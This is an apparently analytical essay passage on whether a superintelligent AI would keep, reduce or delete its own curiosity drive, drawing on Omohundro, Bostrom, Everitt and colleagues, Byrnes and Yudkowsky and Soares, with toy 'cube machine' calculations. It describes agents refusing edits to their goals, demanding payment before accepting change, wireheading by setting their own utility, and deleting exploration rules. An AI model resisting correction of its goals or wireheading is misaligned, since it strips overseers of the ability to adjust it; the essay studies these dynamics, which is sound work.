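The essay argues that AIs can often get the knowledge in other ways. A kitten has to learn by playing because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into it, whereas a robot cat could start with the skills of every robot cat before it. AIs can also learn from simulations, or from the record of what humans have already tried, which probably includes hundreds of thousands of years of video of people doing things like dangerous stunts. Language models support this argument, because they have become very capable with little or no curiosity bonus. But they learned from people who were curious, and an AI that goes beyond human knowledge will no longer have people to learn from.

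The conditions also concern how curiosity arises. A mature superintelligence would meet most of them, since it would have an excellent memory, a long future and many uses for knowledge. It might have nothing left to learn that was worth the effort. But its training would be over by then, and a drive that had emerged under the right conditions wouldn't necessarily disappear when one of them no longer held.

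### Telling a drive from a calculation

As with the cube machine's laboratories, watching an AI explore won't settle whether it has a drive to explore. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* proposes a behavioural test in which researchers offer the agent two actions that are about equally good for its task, one more informative than the other. They check whether the agent prefers the more informative action and whether that preference disappears when they switch off its internal curiosity signal. For AIs whose workings nobody can inspect, the paper recommends concluding only that curiosity "has not been demonstrated" until somebody tests them.

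The first half of that test isn't enough to answer the question about maturity, because by Good's theorem even an agent with no curiosity has reason to take free information it might use. A stricter test would put the agent in a world it had already mastered and offer it facts that couldn't help with its task, in exchange for a little reward. An agent that kept accepting would have terminal curiosity, a drive that persists after it stops being useful. Researchers can run this test on small systems now, since even a simple agent can master a small enough maze.

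A positive result would show that training can leave such a drive, but not that a superintelligence would have one, because its developers might train it differently and it might be able to rewrite itself. A negative result would be harder to interpret. An agent with a drive for learning progress has nothing left to learn in a maze it knows completely, so it behaves exactly like an agent that never had the drive. The two would behave differently only if someone opened a door to a new room.

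## Whether an agent would remove its own curiosity

A superintelligence could probably edit its own code or build a successor to replace itself. Any drive it acquired in training would then last only if the agent chose to keep it. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *If Anyone Builds It* that even an AI that starts out with a basic curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation.

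### The replacement argument

Whatever an agent with finite resources wants, it can get more of it by wasting less, so it has a reason to be efficient even if it doesn't value efficiency for its own sake. A curiosity drive is wasteful because it is only a rough guide to which information is useful. It can lead an agent to spend time on pointless puzzle games, and it can go out of date. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people were long satisfied with the idea that Thor throws lightning when he is angry, while students today are often bored by the mathematics of lightning, which is far more useful. Evolution hasn't had time to adapt human curiosity to science.

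Suppose the cube machine has a drive to investigate every odd reading from its sensors. Each investigation uses resources worth 10 cubes, and one reading in ten leads to a discovery worth 150. With this drive, the machine gains an average of 0.1 × 150 − 10 = 5 cubes per reading. If it instead calculated in advance which readings were useful, it would gain 0.1 × (150 − 10) = 14 cubes per reading, minus the resources used by the calculation. The machine should replace the drive if the calculation uses less than 9 cubes' worth of resources per reading. Otherwise it should keep the drive as a rule of thumb.

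The drive becomes less worthwhile as the machine runs out of useful things to find. If only one odd reading in a hundred leads to something useful, the drive loses an average of 8.5 cubes per reading. The machine would then do better to switch the drive off, even with nothing to replace it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an agent without the drive has no reason to add it. People open car doors to get into cars, and it would be strange for them to want a pill that made them feel delighted each time they opened one. The pill wouldn't make them any better at buying groceries, and it might make them worse if they got addicted to opening and closing the door without getting in. Similarly, a chess player will probably play better by protecting pawns when that helps to win than by becoming emotionally attached to them.

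The cube machine would refuse to be made curious, even if it agreed that the change would make it happy and that it would never want to go back, because a curious version of it would spend some of its resources on happiness and make fewer cubes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to offering you a pill that would make you care about titanium cubes above everything else. You would beg to stay that way afterwards, but that is no reason to take the pill. An AI that did want to feel good could make itself feel good all the time, instead of only when it discovered something.

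The comparisons with car doors and pawns are better arguments against adding a love of discovery than for removing one. If you already loved opening car doors, you might not want a pill that stopped you loving it. The attachment to pawns looks like a flaw only because we assume the player cares about nothing but winning. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this in a footnote, saying that the pressure towards efficiency applies to AIs that don't otherwise prefer to pursue information in an emotional way.

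Adding an interest can also make sense for an agent that has trouble motivating itself. A commenter on *Is it rational to modify one's utility function* discusses someone who wants to be a diplomat but isn't interested in foreign policy. This person might benefit from learning to enjoy foreign policy papers for their own sake, although the interest could compete with their original goals if the papers stopped being useful. Humans need this kind of help because it is hard to read hundreds of dull papers out of duty, whereas the cube machine could read them without any added interest.

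### Why an agent would keep its goals

An agent that can rewrite its methods can also rewrite its goals, but it usually has a reason not to. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), predicting that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions, which represent what they want. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning them, it would work against everything it had wanted before, so an agent that foresees this will refuse the change.

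Bostrom makes the same argument and adds that it covers only terminal goals, since an agent will routinely change its instrumental goals as it learns more. He thinks keeping its goals may matter more to software, which can copy itself and switch bodies, than preserving any particular copy.

In Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die and knows he would kill some of them if he took it. For the same reason, a machine that wants paperclips would refuse a pill that made it stop wanting them.

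This property is called *reflective stability*. Arbital's *Reflective stability* defines an agent as reflectively stable in some respect if it would only build successors, or turn itself into agents, that think the same way in that respect. Wanting paperclips is normally reflectively stable, but satisficing may not be. A satisficing agent would accept building another like itself, but it might also build one that always looks for the best plan, since that would be good enough too.

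Terminal curiosity is reflectively stable for the same reason as any other terminal goal, such as making paperclips. An agent that values discovery for its own sake can foresee that it would discover less if it stopped caring, which its present goals count as a loss. But an agent that has never valued discovery this way has no reason to start. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* distinguishes such differences in goals from ordinary mistakes. An AI that misunderstands general relativity will probably correct itself as it gets more intelligent, because accurate physics helps with almost any goal. It won't correct a "wrong" goal in the same way, because it doesn't see the goal as a mistake. So two superintelligences could know all the same facts but differ in whether they value discovery, and neither would have a reason to change.

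### Three ways to judge an edit

The argument for keeping goals depends on how an agent judges its own future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, model agents that can change their goals or their way of choosing actions at every step. They compare three kinds:

- A *hedonistic* agent judges the future by the goals it will have then. Its best move is to adopt a goal that every possible outcome satisfies perfectly. If the most it can score is 1 per step and its discount factor is 0.9, this guarantees it a total of 10, the maximum.
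- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present goals but doesn't realise that editing itself will change what it does. It is indifferent between edits, so it may ruin itself by accident.
- A *realistic* agent judges the future by its present goals and foresees how each edit would change its behaviour. Everitt and colleagues prove that whatever edits it makes, its later versions will act as well by the original goals as the original agent would have.

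In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 forever. A hedonistic agent uses the bug and stops trying to win at chess. A realistic agent predicts that its later self would stop trying to win, so it leaves its utility function unchanged.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved a similar result for agents that edit themselves only when they expect a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition. Their realistic agent may choose freely between equally good edits, but it still makes only harmless ones.

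The theorem of Everitt and colleagues allows the goal of a knowledge-seeking agent, so it covers an agent that values only learning. A realistic knowledge-seeker, which understands an edit to itself and judges it by its present goals, would keep its curiosity. A hedonistic one would make itself perfectly satisfied and might never learn anything again. An ignorant one might delete its curiosity while tidying its code. Terminal curiosity is therefore safe only in a realistic agent, and Everitt and colleagues warn that systems built by reinforcement learning may be hedonistic instead.

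They also point out that a realistic agent may stop itself from exploring by deleting a rule that makes it occasionally try random actions. Suppose the cube machine picks a random process for 1% of its runs, and each of those runs makes 50 fewer cubes than the best process it knows would. Over a million runs, the rule loses it 500,000 cubes. It will delete the rule unless it expects what it learns from the random runs to gain it at least that many. The theorem doesn't prevent this, because the rule affects how the machine acts without being part of its goal.

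Deleting the rule could be a mistake, because the machine, like AIXI, may be wrong about a process it has never tried, and the random tests may be the only thing that would correct the error.

The theorem assumes that the agent's goals aren't about its own code and that its edits affect the world only through its later actions. Where these assumptions fail, an agent may have good reasons to change what it wants. Bostrom mentions agents that want to have particular goals, such as one that wants to become compassionate. An agent could likewise want to become curious. Omohundro describes an agent that adds a desire for retribution to its goals and reveals this to its rivals to deter attacks. Similarly, neighbours who feared what a curious agent might set off could offer it resources in exchange for giving up its curiosity in a way they could check.

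Omohundro and Bostrom also note that an agent might delete part of its utility function to save storage space, if that part is very unlikely to affect a decision again. This could happen to a mature agent that valued discovery and had nothing left to discover. Omohundro thinks such cases are probably unlikely. Deleting a simple liking for discovery would also save very little space.

### Cubes and discoveries

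A small example shows how the same edit can be a disaster for one agent and an improvement for another. Suppose an agent has 100 units of resources to divide between making cubes, C, and making discoveries, D. It values both for their own sake, and judges the result by

C + 20 ln(1 + D)

where ln is the natural logarithm, so each further discovery is worth less than the one before. An extra unit of discovery adds about 20/(1 + D) to the score and takes away one cube. The two are equal when D is 19. The agent therefore makes 81 cubes and 19 discoveries, and scores 81 + 20 ln 20, or about 140.9.

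If someone offered to delete the agent's interest in discovery, it would refuse. It can foresee that without this interest it would put all 100 units into cubes, and that its later self would be pleased to have 100 cubes instead of 81. But it has to decide by its current values, under which 100 cubes and no discoveries score only 100, less than 81 cubes plus the discoveries it would otherwise make. Its fearful neighbours would have to offer it more than 40.9 extra cubes to change its mind.

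A different agent also spends 19 units on discoveries, but only because training left it with a drive to do so. It wants only cubes. Spending D units on discoveries improves its furnaces, which adds 5 ln(1 + D) cubes to its output. With the drive, it ends up with 81 + 5 ln 20, or about 96 cubes. If it deleted the drive and did no research, it would have 100. If it replaced the drive with a calculation of how much research produces the most cubes, it would spend 4 units on research and have about 104. It would accept either edit but prefer the replacement.

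Suppose a third agent gets the same extra 5 ln(1 + D) cubes from its discoveries and also values the discoveries for their own sake at 5 ln(1 + D). The discoveries are then worth 10 ln(1 + D) to it in total, so it would like to spend 9 units on them, but its drive makes it spend 19.

| Why the agent values discoveries | Keep the drive | Delete it and do no research | Choose the best amount of research |
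|---|---|---|---|
| For their own sake | 140.9 | 100 | 140.9 (19 units) |
| Only as a means to cubes | 96.0 | 100 | 104.0 (4 units) |
| Some of both | 111.0 | 100 | 114.0 (9 units) |

The third agent would refuse to have its curiosity deleted but would gladly reduce it. If its only options were to keep the drive unchanged or lose it completely, it would keep it. An agent that can edit itself precisely might therefore lose more of its curiosity than an agent with crude tools, which would have to keep the part it didn't want along with the part it valued.

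Removing a curiosity drive can increase research. If spending D units on research added 50 ln(1 + D) cubes, an agent that wanted only cubes would do best to spend 49 units. If its drive stopped research at 19 units, the agent would remove the drive so that it could investigate more.

### Drives that an agent only partly endorses

A real agent may not know which row of the table describes it. Omohundro expects an AI's designers to leave its goals implicit in complicated algorithms, so it will have to work out what it wants before it can safely edit itself. Suppose an agent isn't sure whether it values discoveries for their own sake, as the first agent does, or only as a means, as the second does. By deleting the drive, it would gain 4 cubes if discoveries are only a means, but lose the equivalent of 40.9 if they aren't. It should keep the drive if it thinks there is more than about a 9% chance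 that it values discoveries for their own sake. It also has a good reason to study itself before it decides, since it may not be able to undo the edit.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that whether an AI keeps its curiosity depends on whether it is fond of it. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, written for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI with an impulse to investigate, but without the emotional machinery that would make it fond of that impulse, is liable to decide that it has outgrown the impulse. Humans are fond of their curiosity, and they also become fond of things that began as means. Someone who moves to another city may slightly miss the drive to a shop they had visited a hundred times. If AIs form attachments in anything like this way, an instrumental impulse to investigate could become terminal curiosity before the AI was able to edit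 it.

Timing would then matter a great deal. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes considers an AI that locks in some of its own desires during training. Which desires it locks in depends on which it has by then, and those could depend on its training environment or even on the random numbers used to start training. Two AIs from the same developer might therefore end up with different attitudes to discovery.

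Byrnes regards goal preservation as a very strong default but not a certainty. He imagines a man in the middle of a long project to prevent nuclear war. Someone offers him a drug that would leave him at peace with the world as it is. He refuses because he wants the project to succeed, and he would stop working on it if he took the drug. The argument for goal preservation is most convincing for desires like his, which are about what the world will be like in the distant future. But an agent can also have other desires, and some of them may lead it to accept a change or even look for one. People often welcome the changes in what they want as they get older, and think of themselves as wiser.

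Byrnes acknowledges the cynical reply that people are only making the best of something they can't prevent. That reply weakens the comparison, because an AI with access to its own code could prevent it. Still, people do let some desires go even when they could try to keep them. In the earlier essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes says he wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but would mind very much if he gradually stopped loving his children. An AI might regard its curiosity in either way. If its curiosity is more like a taste in ice cream, the AI might neither remove nor defend it, and further training could change it in any direction.

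The same essay points out that desires needn't be consistent. A person can want to get up early and also want to stay in bed, and the same plan can seem attractive or unattractive depending on how they think about it. An agent with inconsistent desires has no single score by which to judge an edit to itself. It might approve of its curiosity when thinking about a beautiful theorem and resent it when thinking about lost cubes. Whether its curiosity survives could then depend on what it happens to be thinking about when it can edit itself, unless it first sorts out what it wants overall.

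Wanting to keep its goals can also make an agent explore less. A person might never try an addictive drug because they don't want to start craving it. Byrnes uses the term *deliberate incomplete exploration* for when an agent avoids situations because they would change what it wants. The cube machine might refuse to run a simulation of a rich alien culture if it thought the experience could give it a taste for poetry. An agent that loved discovery might also avoid discoveries that could make it stop caring about making others.

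An agent can also want to keep its goals and fail. Arbital notes that keeping them takes skill at self-modification, or enough caution for the agent to leave its own code alone until it has that skill. An AI that began rewriting itself too early could destroy a love of discovery that it would have wanted to keep. A careless edit could also turn a useful habit of investigating into something the AI valued for its own sake, and the AI would then have the usual reason to keep it.

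### Which kinds of curiosity would survive

An agent can value discoveries without valuing the urge that leads to them. A scientist who loves understanding things might be happy to lose the urge that keeps her awake over crossword puzzles, as long as she kept understanding as much as before. An agent with terminal curiosity could likewise replace its drive with a calculation of which discoveries it would value most. It would keep the drive only if it also cared about feeling curious, or if the drive was the most efficient way to get the discoveries.

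For a realistic agent that is good at editing itself, leaving aside deals with others, the likely results are:

| What the agent has | What it would probably do |
|---|---|
| A drive it doesn't value, which wastes resources | Delete it or replace it with a calculation |
| A drive it doesn't value, which is cheap and useful | Keep it until it stops being useful |
| A drive it values but finds too strong | Turn it down |
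| A love of discoveries | Keep the love, and perhaps replace the drive |
| A love of being curious | Keep both |

To predict whether an agent would remove its own curiosity, you would have to know whether its goals include discovery for its own sake, and whether it judges edits to itself by those goals. You would also need to know how well it can edit itself and how much curiosity hinders its other goals. Its intelligence alone is very weak evidence of whether it has discovery as a goal.

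If an agent gives up reward for useless facts in a maze it has mastered, it might love discovery, or it might only have a drive that it would rather be without. Researchers could try to tell the difference by offering to switch the drive off. An agent that had only the drive would have reason to accept. One that loved discovery would have reason to refuse, but an agent might also refuse because it was cautious about any change to its code. The researchers would therefore also need to offer to switch off a habit that was plainly useless to the agent, and see whether it refused.
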